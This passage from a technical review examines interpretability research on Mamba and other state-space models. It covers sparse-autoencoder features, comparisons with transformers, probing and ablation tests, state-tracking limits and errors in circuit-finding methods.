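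The evidence for the convolution's role is narrower. Layer 39 shifts names forward in a model trained on ordinary text, but the causal experiments used only single-token names in four nearly identical sentence templates. Plots showed the same shift for multi-token names and other entities, but these cases were not tested with patching. Arora and colleagues' evidence that convolutions form associations comes only from synthetic data, though they note that other researchers have seen induction-like mechanisms in Mamba models trained on natural language. The difficulty with reversed sequences was also found with small models and synthetic data, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether it persists in larger models or hybrids.

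Almost all the language experiments also study next-word prediction rather than document classification. A Mamba trained on reviews could use its convolution for phrases such as "not bad" and its state to add up sentiment, but the roles could be divided differently. One test would be to patch only the convolution's term from "not" to "bad", separately block the same connection in the recurrence, and compare how much each intervention changes the output margin.

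## Does Mamba use the information that can be read from its activations?

Knowing which component of Mamba moves a name or a fact does not show how the model represents it. After each layer, the smallest Mamba has 768 numbers at every position, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore look for fixed combinations of these numbers, called directions, that represent a property of the text. They can train a probe for a property they already have in mind, or use an algorithm to find candidate properties without specifying them in advance.

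### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For an activation x, it computes

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = Σ_i f_i d_i

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, e_i and b_i determine when the feature is active, and d_i is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

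L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total strength of the features, which keeps most features at zero on any token. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Training needs no labels, and researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

The SAE's loss does not include the model's output, so a feature can describe the activations well without matching anything the model uses. Suppose a model stores enthusiasm in the direction (1, 0) and exclamation marks in the direction (0, 1), and the two always occur together in the SAE's training texts. The activation is then (1, 1). Two features of length 1, one along each direction, reconstruct it with a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature of length 1 along the diagonal reconstructs it equally well with a penalty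 of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even if the model's readout uses only enthusiasm.

A feature's name is therefore a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by subtracting f_i d_i from the activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the name.

### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

If Mamba and transformers learned the same features, much of what researchers know about transformers might apply to Mamba. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with a 160-million-parameter Pythia that has the same tokenizer and training data. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer's output, then ran both models on a million tokens of web text.

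For each Pythia feature i, they searched all of Mamba's features for the best match:

ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, w_j)

The list v_i gives the strength of Pythia feature i on every token, and w_j gives the same for Mamba feature j. Their Pearson correlation, corr, is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. For comparison, the researchers also matched Pythia's features with those of a second Pythia trained from a different random start, and with those of new SAEs trained on the same Pythia.

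| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba's features | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia's features | 0.76 |
| Features from new SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Mamba's features were thus almost as similar to Pythia's as those of another Pythia model. Matching individual neurons instead of SAE features showed almost no similarity between the architectures. Matched features tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 6 of Mamba's 24. RWKV, another recurrent architecture, gave similar but slightly lower correlations.

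The features with the closest matches were the simplest. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, and features with correlations that high typically respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features for more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Most features with correlations below 0.2 had no pattern that the researchers could interpret.

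Some of this similarity may come from the shared input rather than what the models learned. Even an untrained network's activations identify the current token, so an SAE trained on them could also find single-token features. Adding an untrained Mamba to the comparison would show how much of the average of 0.74 depends on training.

Wang and colleagues also compared how the two models perform induction, which means predicting B at the end of a sequence of the form A B … A. They used path patching, which replaces an activation but lets the change reach the output only along chosen routes. Replacing Mamba's state just before the second A lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 points in layer 17 and by at most about 2 points in any other layer. The result held for gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As.

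Further patches showed that the pair enters layer 17's state one token after B, where the short convolution has combined A with B. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same one-token delay for names. Arora and colleagues' small models also used the convolution to form associations. This experiment extends that finding to a model trained on ordinary text, although the test sequences were random.

The researchers conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, because both join a token to the one before it and retrieve the pair later. This comparison is qualitative. Because the patches replaced whole activations, the experiment also does not show whether the matched SAE features take part in induction.

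In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reported that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features align with a feature in Pythia. They compared the middle layers of the same Mamba and a 70-million-parameter Pythia on 10 million tokens from Wikipedia. They recorded only whether a feature was active on each token and measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

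J = (tokens on which both features are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they found the best match among 32,768 Pythia features and counted it as aligned if J exceeded 0.35.

This threshold is low. If two features are active equally often, a similarity of 0.35 means they share only 52 per cent of their tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold after seeing the best matches, which ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. The highest of these corresponds to sharing 58 per cent of tokens.

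Chance could also produce similarities of this size. If a Mamba feature is active on 40 per cent of tokens and a Pythia feature is active on all of them, J is 0.40 whatever the Mamba feature represents. A few very active Pythia features could therefore match thousands of unrelated Mamba features. The researchers suggest that future work estimate chance overlap from random pairs, but they give no baseline themselves, so the 99.98 per cent figure adds little to the earlier evidence.

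They also interpret the three Mamba features that fell below the threshold. One responds to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and they suggest that such features help reset the state. One could test this by removing the feature and checking whether the state keeps more of the old article. Another responds to unrelated things, including timestamps and slashes in web addresses, and they attribute this mix to Mamba's limited state. But Mamba's SAE had fewer than half as many features as Pythia's, which could also force unrelated patterns to share a feature.

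### Scaling the activations in layer 20

Changing activations gives more direct evidence than comparing when features are active. Mohan and colleagues changed activations in the 130-million-parameter Mamba to test whether a bottleneck in one layer limits the model's performance.

To find the layer, they used stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into parts so that each input uses only a few of them. The entropy of the parts' contributions peaked at 1.19 in layer 20, compared with an average of 1.04 in layers 0 to 18. The researchers interpret this as information passing through a narrow set of parameters, although higher entropy normally means contributions are spread more widely. Removing layer 20 did change the model's output far more than removing either neighbouring layer.

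Within layer 20, they looked for what they call activation subspaces:

1. They computed hidden attention matrices with Ali and colleagues' method and averaged them to get a weight for each token.
2. They used these weights to add up the layer's hidden states, which produced one vector for each text.
3. They selected 668 of 768 components because their values varied most across texts.
4. They set each selected component to zero and measured the change in next-word accuracy.
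5. They multiplied the 435 components whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 2 per cent by 5, and 155 with smaller effects by 2.

The 435 components cannot all contribute separately to accuracy, because losses of at least 2 per cent each would add up to at least 870 per cent. Many of them must depend on one another.

The table shows per-task results for the original model, the model with scaled activations, and Stable-Mamba, a version the researchers redesigned and trained from scratch. The first three tasks come from RULER, a benchmark for long contexts, and the others from the Long Range Arena.

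| Task | Original (%) | Scaled (%) | Stable-Mamba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden item | 84.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Aggregation | 67.0 | 67.0 | 73.0 |
| Question answering | 66.7 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Nested arithmetic | 62.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 |
| Document retrieval | 61.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| Images | 25.0 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| Pathfinder | 60.0 | 74.0 | 95.0 |

Scaling improved five of the seven scores. But the RULER contexts were only 1,000 tokens long, and the Long Range Arena inputs were 100 tokens instead of the usual 1,000 or more, so these are weak tests of long-range memory.

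The control experiment used IFEval, a test of instruction following. Scaling the chosen components in layer 20 left accuracy at 72.5 per cent, the same as without scaling. Scaling random components in that layer reduced accuracy to 67.0 per cent, and scaling the selected kind of component in four nearby layers reduced it to between 59.0 and 69.0 per cent. The chosen intervention therefore did less damage than the alternatives, but it did not improve accuracy.

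Mohan and colleagues report a gain of 17.5 per cent on IFEval and describe it as the largest of Mamba's gains on six benchmarks, yet they give the average gain as 23.32 per cent. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so either the two figures are based on different measures or one of them is wrong.

The researchers applied the same procedure to other architectures, including Mamba-2, DenseMamba and Hyena, which uses long convolutions. Performance improved by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models, including cases with no gain, such as Mamba-2 on the question-answering benchmark TriviaQA. The average is 23.0 per cent without those cases, but excluding failures would raise any average. Larger Mamba models also benefited less. The average RULER score rose by 5.8 points in the smallest model, but by 1.9 and 1.7 points in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

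Stable-Mamba makes seven changes to the architecture, including state updates on several timescales, new gates and a form of sparse attention. Mohan and colleagues present its results as confirmation that the bottleneck limits performance. They say they lacked the computing resources to ablate the changes separately. Attention alone could account for some of the gains, since it helps models retrieve earlier items whether or not layer 20 is a bottleneck.

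In another experiment, ablating components associated with factual knowledge raised Mamba's perplexity for all nine types of fact, by 46 to 475 per cent. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the right word a lower probability. Mamba therefore depends on these components, but to show that they matter specifically for facts, one would also need to ablate equally many random components and measure the effect on other kinds of text.

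### Why can removing a readable variable change nothing?

Synthetic tasks make it easier to test whether a model uses a particular variable, because researchers know which variable it needs. Jiang (2026), in *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, studied three tasks that require an answer at every position:

- **Parity:** given a sequence of zeros and ones, say whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
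- **Bracket matching:** say how many brackets are currently open.
- **Permutations:** each token rearranges three objects in one of two ways, and the model must give the combined rearrangement so far.

Jiang fine-tuned the 130-million-parameter Mamba on each task. In its last layer, probes read parity with 97.9 per cent accuracy and bracket depth with 99.0 per cent. Jiang then removed the direction that each probe used. If ŵ is that direction, with length 1, the new activation is

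h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

The model lost only 0.02 per cent of its accuracy above chance on parity, 0.67 per cent on bracket matching and 0.06 per cent on permutations.

The patching experiment described earlier suggests that Mamba may use the variables, even though these results alone suggest that it does not. Replacing Mamba's activation at a single position in the second-to-last layer closed about 98 per cent of the gap in the correct label's score on parity and bracket matching. The same kind of patch in the last layer automatically closes 100 per cent of the gap, because only a normalization and the readout follow.

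Redundancy can explain both results. Suppose a variable y is either +1 or −1 and the model stores it twice, as the activation (y, y). The model outputs the sign of their sum. The table shows what happens when y is +1.

| Intervention | Activation | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | + |
| Remove the first copy | (0, 1) | 1 | + |
| Remove the second copy | (1, 0) | 1 | + |
| Remove both copies | (0, 0) | 0 | undecided |
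| Patch in the activation for y = −1 | (−1, −1) | −2 | − |

A probe that reads only the first copy of y is always right, but removing its direction changes no answers because the second copy remains. A new probe trained after the removal would reveal that copy. Patching replaces both copies and reverses the answer. The model uses y throughout.

A probe that weighted the copies equally would find the direction (1, 1), and removing that direction would erase both copies. Real activations are rarely so symmetrical. If the noise in the second copy has twice the standard deviation of the noise in the first, the most accurate linear probe weights the first copy four times as heavily as the second. Removing its direction turns (y, y) into about (−0.18y, 0.71y), which still contains y.

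The revised version of Jiang's paper, *Refit the Probe*, therefore uses a more thorough test. Jiang trained a probe, removed its direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this up to 256 times. Jiang then removed all of these directions from the running model to test whether the model needs them and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions. The table shows averages over four training runs, with losses as a percentage of accuracy above chance.

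| Model and task | Probe accuracy before (%) | Probe accuracy after (%) | Performance lost (%) | Lost with random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, parity | 98.0 | 63.5 | 89 | 1 |
| Mamba, brackets | 98.7 | 49.2 | 71 | 10 |
| Pythia, parity | 98.1 | 53.8 | 71 | 2 |
| Pythia, brackets | 98.5 | 42.0 | 92 | 42 |

This is good evidence that Mamba uses the readable information on both tasks. Removing it completely might cause even larger losses, since a new probe did no better than chance in only 4 of the 16 runs. The result for Pythia on brackets is harder to interpret, because removing 256 random directions, a third of the activation, is already very damaging.

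Results for small models were similar, with one exception that Jiang's results do not explain. In one run of a four-layer Mamba trained on parity, removing 23 directions from the last layer left the variable unreadable to a linear probe but did not hurt the model's performance. Information can survive in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses, but if only a normalization and a linear readout follow the last layer, they could use little of it.

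The revision also corrects an error in the original experiments on pretrained Mamba, which removed the direction from a different activation than the one the probe had read. After the correction, removing one direction from layer 19 reduced Mamba's performance on brackets by 46 per cent, even though the probe was most accurate in layer 23, the last layer. In Pythia, too, removal did the most damage in an earlier layer than the one where the probe was most accurate. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore not necessarily the best place to intervene.

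### The task affects which layers hold the state

Jiang also trained four-layer models from scratch to compare where different architectures represent the same variable. In the table below, 0 means a probe does no better than chance and 100 means it is always right.

| Task | Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 11 | 21 | 45 | 100 |
| Parity | Transformer | 11 | 39 | 66 | 100 |
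| Parity | LSTM | 10 | 14 | 20 | 100 |
| Parity | GRU | 43 | 52 | 82 | 100 |
| Permutations | Mamba | 17 | 30 | 56 | 100 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 18 | 29 | 46 | 91 |
| Permutations | LSTM | 14 | 19 | 26 | 100 |
| Permutations | GRU | 24 | 31 | 84 | 100 |
| Brackets | Mamba | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Brackets | LSTM | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
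| Brackets | GRU | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Within each architecture, the layer at which information becomes readable depends heavily on the task. In Mamba, bracket depth can be read almost perfectly after two layers, but parity can't be read that well until the last layer. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks could mistake its pattern for a general property of Mamba.

Differences between architectures are smaller. The original paper reported that parity becomes readable late in recurrent models and gradually in transformers, with the opposite pattern for brackets. But on permutations, the transformer's results are close to Mamba's. The GRU's high value for parity in layer 0 comes from one of four runs.

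One likely reason for Mamba's pattern is that bracket depth is a running sum, which rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing one. A linear state with slow decay can hold such a sum. Parity has to switch at every 1, but Mamba's update multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1, which can shrink the state but never reverse its sign. Jiang cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues (2025) that linear recurrent networks with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity. Mamba may therefore need the nonlinear steps of several layers to approximate parity. On sequences three times as long as those in training, its accuracy on parity was 77 per cent and the LSTM's was 100 per cent.

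This does not explain the LSTM, in which the update is nonlinear but parity also becomes readable only in the last layer. Jiang first attributed the difference between tasks to whether a model updates a running value or tracks a stack of open brackets, but the revised paper points out that bracket depth is itself a running value. Jiang also wrote down predictions for three new tasks before training models on them, and none held for both Mamba and the transformer. The revised paper drops the classification, and it is unknown which property of a task determines the layer where the information becomes readable.

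A more controlled experiment changed only the training labels and found that, in the small models tested, they determine what a probe can find. Some four-layer models learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket in a sequence, and others learned to predict the depth from the same sequences. Probes reading the type from layer 2 were 80 per cent accurate in Mambas trained on type and 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing, in Mambas trained on depth. For transformers, the figures were 96 and 54 per cent.

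The difference disappeared in 1.4-billion-parameter models when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy. A large pretrained model may therefore retain information that its current task does not require, so a successful probe is weaker evidence that the model uses that information.

Jiang also fine-tuned the pretrained models to predict bracket depth in real Python functions. Probe accuracy came within one percentage point of its best value 55 per cent of the way through Pythia's layers and 83 per cent of the way through Mamba's. The task provides limited evidence about computation, because most tokens have shallow nesting and probes on the input layer were already more than 80 per cent accurate.

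### Testing whether a classifier uses a feature

Suppose a probe can read from a Mamba review classifier whether "not" applies to the current adjective. Three tests together would justify saying that the classifier uses this feature:

1. **Probe:** the probe should work on new reviews and do better than one trained on shuffled labels or one given only word counts.
2. **Removal:** researchers should remove directions until a newly trained probe fails, then run the classifier. Its output margin should change on reviews with negation, change little on others, and change more than it does when they remove equally many random directions.
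3. **Patch:** for pairs of reviews that differ only in negation, copying the whole activation from one to the other should shift the margin. Copying only the part that lies in the removed directions should produce most of the same shift, and copying only the rest should produce little of it.

The whole-activation patch is necessary because patching a single direction can create an effect that never occurs in the unpatched model. For example, suppose the activation is (y, 0) and the output equals the second number, so the model ignores y. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from y = −1 to y = +1 changes (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. Copying the whole activation instead gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0, which correctly shows that the model ignores y.

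Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's work on the GRU comes closest to this standard on real reviews, because they compared removing the modifier directions with removing random ones. For Mamba, the closest result is Jiang's on parity. Removal and patching both had large effects, but the patch replaced the whole activation and the data were synthetic.

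## Which parts of the computation are hard to characterise, and why?

To remove a direction from a model's activations, as Jiang did, researchers must first choose the direction. The model's outputs don't determine which direction to choose in the state of a linear recurrence, because many sets of coordinates for that state give exactly the same outputs. Nonlinear steps, updates that depend on the text, and errors in the methods for finding mechanisms also make the computation hard to characterise.

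### The state has no fixed axes

Gu, Goel and Ré pointed out that changing the state's coordinates with any invertible matrix P leaves every output the same, as long as A, B and C become P A P⁻¹, P B and C P⁻¹. The outputs stay the same because every P⁻¹P cancels in the kernel.

The two versions of the model can look very different internally. Suppose a layer has two state units, one that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and one that keeps 0.5. All the weights in B and C are 1. The table compares this layer with an equivalent one whose units hold the sum and the difference of the original two.

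| | Original units | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Share each unit keeps per step | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Share each unit passes to the other | 0 | 0.2 |
| Units that receive the input | both | first only |
| Units that feed the output | both | first only |
| Start of the kernel | 2, 1.4, 1.06 | 2, 1.4, 1.06 |
| The same with the second unit held at zero | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 2, 1.4, 0.98 |

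Removing the second unit halves the layer's immediate response in one version and leaves it unchanged in the other. The result of ablating a single state unit therefore depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the model.

Single neurons in ordinary networks are hard to interpret because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, they often respond to several unrelated features. Units in a linear state are even harder to interpret because they lack the individual nonlinear function that ties each neuron to a particular axis. In an S4D classifier, the features that enter GELU have fixed axes, so they are better candidates for naming than the state units.

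Requiring A to be diagonal removes most of the freedom in choosing a basis for the state. If A and P A P⁻¹ are both diagonal and the eigenvalues all differ, the change of basis P can only reorder the modes and multiply each one by a nonzero constant. Each mode keeps its eigenvalue and the product C_n B_n, but B_n and C_n have no separate meaning because their individual values depend on that arbitrary constant.

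For a complex mode, the constant can also change the phase. Multiplying μ_4 by i and dividing its output weights by i leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but turns Re(μ_4 μ_8) into −Im(μ_4 μ_8). When Shikder and colleagues compare the average of Re(μ_4 μ_8) between two classes of brain signals, the result therefore depends partly on the choice of constant, although the product's contribution to the output margin does not.

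Placing the modes on a ring is also a choice. Shikder and colleagues construct the network as K = F D F†, where D holds the eigenvalues and the columns of F are waves around the ring. Any other unitary matrix in place of F would give a different network with the same outputs. Even with F fixed, there are 64! (about 10⁸⁹) ways to assign 64 modes to 64 waves. The waves all travel at the same speed only because the researchers matched the modes to the waves in order of frequency.

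Mamba-2 has still more freedom. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write its update as

h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + γ_t B_t x_t

where the single number α_t multiplies the whole state h. Since P α_t P⁻¹ = α_t for every P, the update looks the same in all coordinates, and its decay rates don't pick out any modes.

### How many terms would a complete formula need?

Even the first two orders of Shikder and colleagues' power series contain many terms. Their model has 64 complex modes, and taking the real part adds each mode's conjugate, giving 128 variables. The number of distinct products of r variables, allowing repeats, is 128 × 129 × … × (127 + r) / r!.

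| Order | Distinct products |
|---|---|
| 1 | 128 |
| 2 | 8,256 |
| 3 | 357,760 |
| 4 | 11,716,640 |

The 2,080 pairs mentioned earlier don't include products that involve conjugates. GELU's series has no third-order term, but adding a constant to its input would introduce one.

The expansion gets much longer with depth. If a quadratic replaces the nonlinear step in each layer, the first layer gives products of two inputs, the second gives products of four, and the twelfth reaches degree 2¹², or 4,096. CodeSSM has 12 layers, each of which multiplies the outputs of two kernels, so it could reach this degree even without any other nonlinear step.

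A high degree does not rule out a short description. For example, x⁴⁰⁹⁶ is just x squared twelve times. What matters is how many variables each step uses. For the one-layer classifier, collect the real and imaginary parts of the modes into a list v of 128 numbers. The second-order part of the output margin is then the average over positions of

vᵀ Q v, with Q = 0.399 Σ_ℓ w_ℓ r_ℓ r_ℓᵀ

Here r_ℓ contains the weights that produce feature ℓ from v, and w_ℓ is the difference between the two classes' readout weights for that feature. The matrix Q has 8,256 separate entries.

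A short description could exist in two cases. If Q is sparse, only a few entries matter, and a researcher can list the corresponding pairs. If Q has low rank, a few patterns e_i are enough:

vᵀ Q v ≈ Σ_i q_i (e_i · v)²

Each term measures the power of one filter's output. With a rank of 3, the second-order part would consist of three filters, each with a weight for how strongly it favours one class. A matrix can have a rank of 1 and no zero entries, so a researcher who examined one pair of modes at a time could miss a very simple mechanism. Unlike sparsity, rank does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Shikder and colleagues report neither the rank nor the sparsity for their model.

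In a deeper model, it may be that only a few combinations of variables in each layer affect later layers. The GRU trained on Yelp reviews was close to this, since its hidden state's position along a line and two modifier directions explained most of its behaviour.

Some nonlinear functions have no power series that works everywhere. GELU's series converges for every input, but the series for SiLU, which Mamba uses, converges only between −π and π. ReLU has a corner at zero, so its series around 1, which is the input itself, and its series around −1, which is 0, are each wrong on the other side of zero. Max pooling has a corner wherever two positions tie for the largest value.

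The vulnerability detectors trained on ReVeal use both ReLU and max pooling. For any one program, the S4D-only detector still has a simple formula, because each feature contributes either its value at the token where it is largest or nothing. But those tokens change from program to program, and with 64 features and 256 tokens there are 256⁶⁴ possible combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. A short description that covers every program would be possible only if most of these combinations never occurred or didn't affect the answer.

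### When the decay depends on the text

In Mamba, the decay is itself a function of the input. Consider one mode with A = −a and step size Δ_t. Between positions s and t, the state shrinks by a factor of

e^(−aΔ_(s+1)) × … × e^(−aΔ_t) = e^(−a(Δ_(s+1) + … + Δ_t))

Each token can add a different amount to the sum in the exponent, which determines how much of the state remains. If a is 1, a hundred filler words with steps of 0.001 leave 90 per cent of the state, while a single word with a step of 2 leaves 14 per cent. The mode decays at a fixed rate per unit of this sum but not per token, so it has no fixed kernel or frequency spectrum along the text.

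Predicting how long a word will remain in the state requires predicting the step sizes. This is difficult because the step sizes in layer 20 depend on the outputs of all the earlier layers, which depend on their own states. The vectors B_t and C_t also change with the text. A hidden attention matrix records the combined result for one text but doesn't show how the weights would change if a word changed. Shikder and colleagues leave extending their formula to Mamba for future work.

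The clock exists because Mamba's update matrices are diagonal. Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* that updates that vary with the input share one set of modes only if they commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Multiplying by 0.9 and by 0.1 gives the same result in either order, but the order of cup swaps can matter. If a ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 puts it in position 3, while the opposite order puts it in position 2. A layer with shared modes is easier to analyse but poorly suited to tracking such swaps.

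### What can a fixed number of layers track?

Following a situation through a series of updates is called state tracking. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that models like S4 and Mamba cannot track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects through sequences of every length. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The number of layers stays the same as the input grows.
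- The number of bits in each value grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.
- The update matrix is either the same at every position, as in S4, or diagonal, as in Mamba.
- Two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, are different. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that check whether at least k of their inputs are on. Such circuits do almost all their work in parallel. NC1 allows circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC1, so if TC0 contained it, the two classes would be the same.

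The proof starts from the unrolled state, which is a sum of terms

A_i A_(i−1) … A_(j+1) B_j x_j

Fixed-depth circuits can do the addition, so only the product of matrices might require working through the sequence step by step. If A is fixed, the product is a power of A. If the matrices are diagonal, each diagonal entry of the product is a product of numbers. Fixed-depth circuits can compute both, so they can simulate each layer and any fixed number of stacked layers. This argument doesn't cover products of arbitrary matrices.

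The proof works only for five or more objects, because rearrangements of up to four break down into simpler problems in which order does not matter. Jiang's permutation task used three objects, so Mamba's success on it does not contradict the theorem. Mamba also cannot necessarily solve every problem in TC0. Parity is in TC0, but Mamba's accuracy on it fell on sequences longer than those in training.

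Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three synthetic tasks with 60 possible updates each, and measured how many layers each model needed to exceed 90 per cent accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every length tested, up to about 20 updates. S4, Mamba and the transformer needed more layers for longer sequences on the two tasks where order mattered, including one in TC0. The transformer needed at least as many layers as the SSMs, and often more.

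If a Mamba classifier seems to track variables through real programs, and those programs can encode arbitrary rearrangements of five values, the classifier must be using a shortcut that fails on some long enough input. For example, it might track only the last few assignments or rely on print statements that reveal the current values. An explanation should identify the shortcut and predict where it fails. Adding assignments to the same program would test that prediction. The theorem does not give the length at which the shortcut fails, and a model with many layers may handle every program in its test set.

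The difficulty also depends on how the input is written. Merrill and colleagues showed that tracking a chess game is as hard as tracking five objects if each move is written only as its starting and ending squares. Their construction uses twelve such moves to swap two pieces. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. The limit matters little for reviews that a classifier can judge by adding up positive and negative words, because that sum is in TC0.

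### Updates that can swap and rotate

Mamba-3 can rotate its state by an angle that depends on the token, so it can track parity by turning the state 180 degrees at every 1. According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), Mamba-3 had a scaled accuracy of 100 per cent on parity and 95.26 per cent on counting in threes, compared with 3.91 and 0.04 for Mamba-2. A version with the same rotation at every token scored 4.05 and 0.85. But rotations of separate modes commute, so Mamba-3 is still subject to the limit on five objects.

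DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, can swap entries of its state. Its update matrix is I − β k kᵀ, where the token determines the number β and the unit vector k. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix swaps the first two entries. If β cannot exceed 1, the update can only shrink the state along k. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds a similar reflection to Mamba-3 and reports better tracking of five objects within one block.

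Terzić and colleagues instead multiply a diagonal matrix by one that moves each entry of the state to a chosen place. One layer whose state has N entries can then track any system with N possible states. On a synthetic task that described the updates in English sentences, a hybrid of this model and a transformer succeeded, while hybrids with diagonal SSMs failed even at the lengths used in training.

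*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ranks these designs by the problems they can solve, with diagonal updates at the bottom, DeltaNet higher and nonlinear recurrent networks at the top. In the paper's experiments, only the nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to a nonlinear recurrence, with a matrix as its state. The more capable designs are harder to analyse because DeltaNet's updates no longer share fixed modes and a nonlinear recurrence can't be unrolled into a simple sum.

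Even so, one state-tracking mechanism was easy to find. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a DeltaNet with 280 million parameters on artificial Python sessions that rearranged five variables and occasionally printed some of their values. The model learned to track the variables and continued to do so in longer sessions. Theory predicts that a swap needs a β of about 2, and one head in layer 12 consistently used that value. When the researchers reduced the range of β in one head of that layer at a time, accuracy fell only when they restricted this head, which confirmed the prediction.

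Real code is harder because some updates are hidden. Suppose a program swaps two values with probability one half, then prints a result showing that no swap occurred. Before the print statement, the correct probabilities of no swap and a swap are (½, ½). Ruling out the swap leaves (½, 0), which the model must rescale to (1, 0). A linear update cannot do this in general, because the scaling factor depends on the state. If the same events happen 20 times without rescaling, the remaining value falls below one millionth. Siems and colleagues prove that this kind of decay occurs on some sequences. They also note that better state tracking has so far brought only modest gains on real tasks.

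### Errors in the methods that find circuits

A search may miss a mechanism even when it is simple. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ranked Mamba's connections with edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the output. This assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. If the output is a² and a patch changes a from 1 to 2, the output rises by 3, but the gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2.

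Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

½ δᵀ H δ + a smaller remainder

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. In the example, the first term is exactly the missing 1. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, it ranged from 7.41 to 68.65 per cent. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate.

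Correcting for the second-order term usually reduced the error, but not always by much. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a correction split into five steps reduced the error on a name-prediction task from 19.78 to 3.54 per cent, but on factual recall only from 53.19 to 48.69 per cent. In a smaller Pythia model, a one-step correction more than doubled the error on the name-prediction task.

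The score used to judge a finished circuit can also mislead. Researchers usually replace every signal outside the circuit, for example with activations from another prompt, and measure how closely the output distribution matches the original. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit with the better score reproduced fewer of the model's answers in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss in these pairs was small, at 0.9 to 2 percentage points, but replacing the outside signals with zeros produced much larger losses in some tests.

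Geng and colleagues also used ten small models with known mechanisms. Edge attribution patching usually found circuits that reproduced more than 95 per cent of the answers, but on two tasks its circuits averaged only 59 and 26 per cent. A version of the method that averages gradients along the path from one activation to the other scored 100 per cent on both tasks. The known circuits did not always score highest.

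The researchers attribute these errors partly to the replaced signals, which put the circuit in unusual conditions. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, but counted a restoration as successful only if it also worked on new prompts.

All the models in these two studies are transformers, so the error rates do not carry over directly to SSMs. The problems could be worse in Mamba because its gates and step sizes multiply other activations, which adds to the curvature that attribution patching ignores. Replacing a signal at one position can also alter the state at every later position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso checked their final circuit by replacing the activations outside it. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, but not whether the initial ranking wrongly left out other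 connections that the full model uses.

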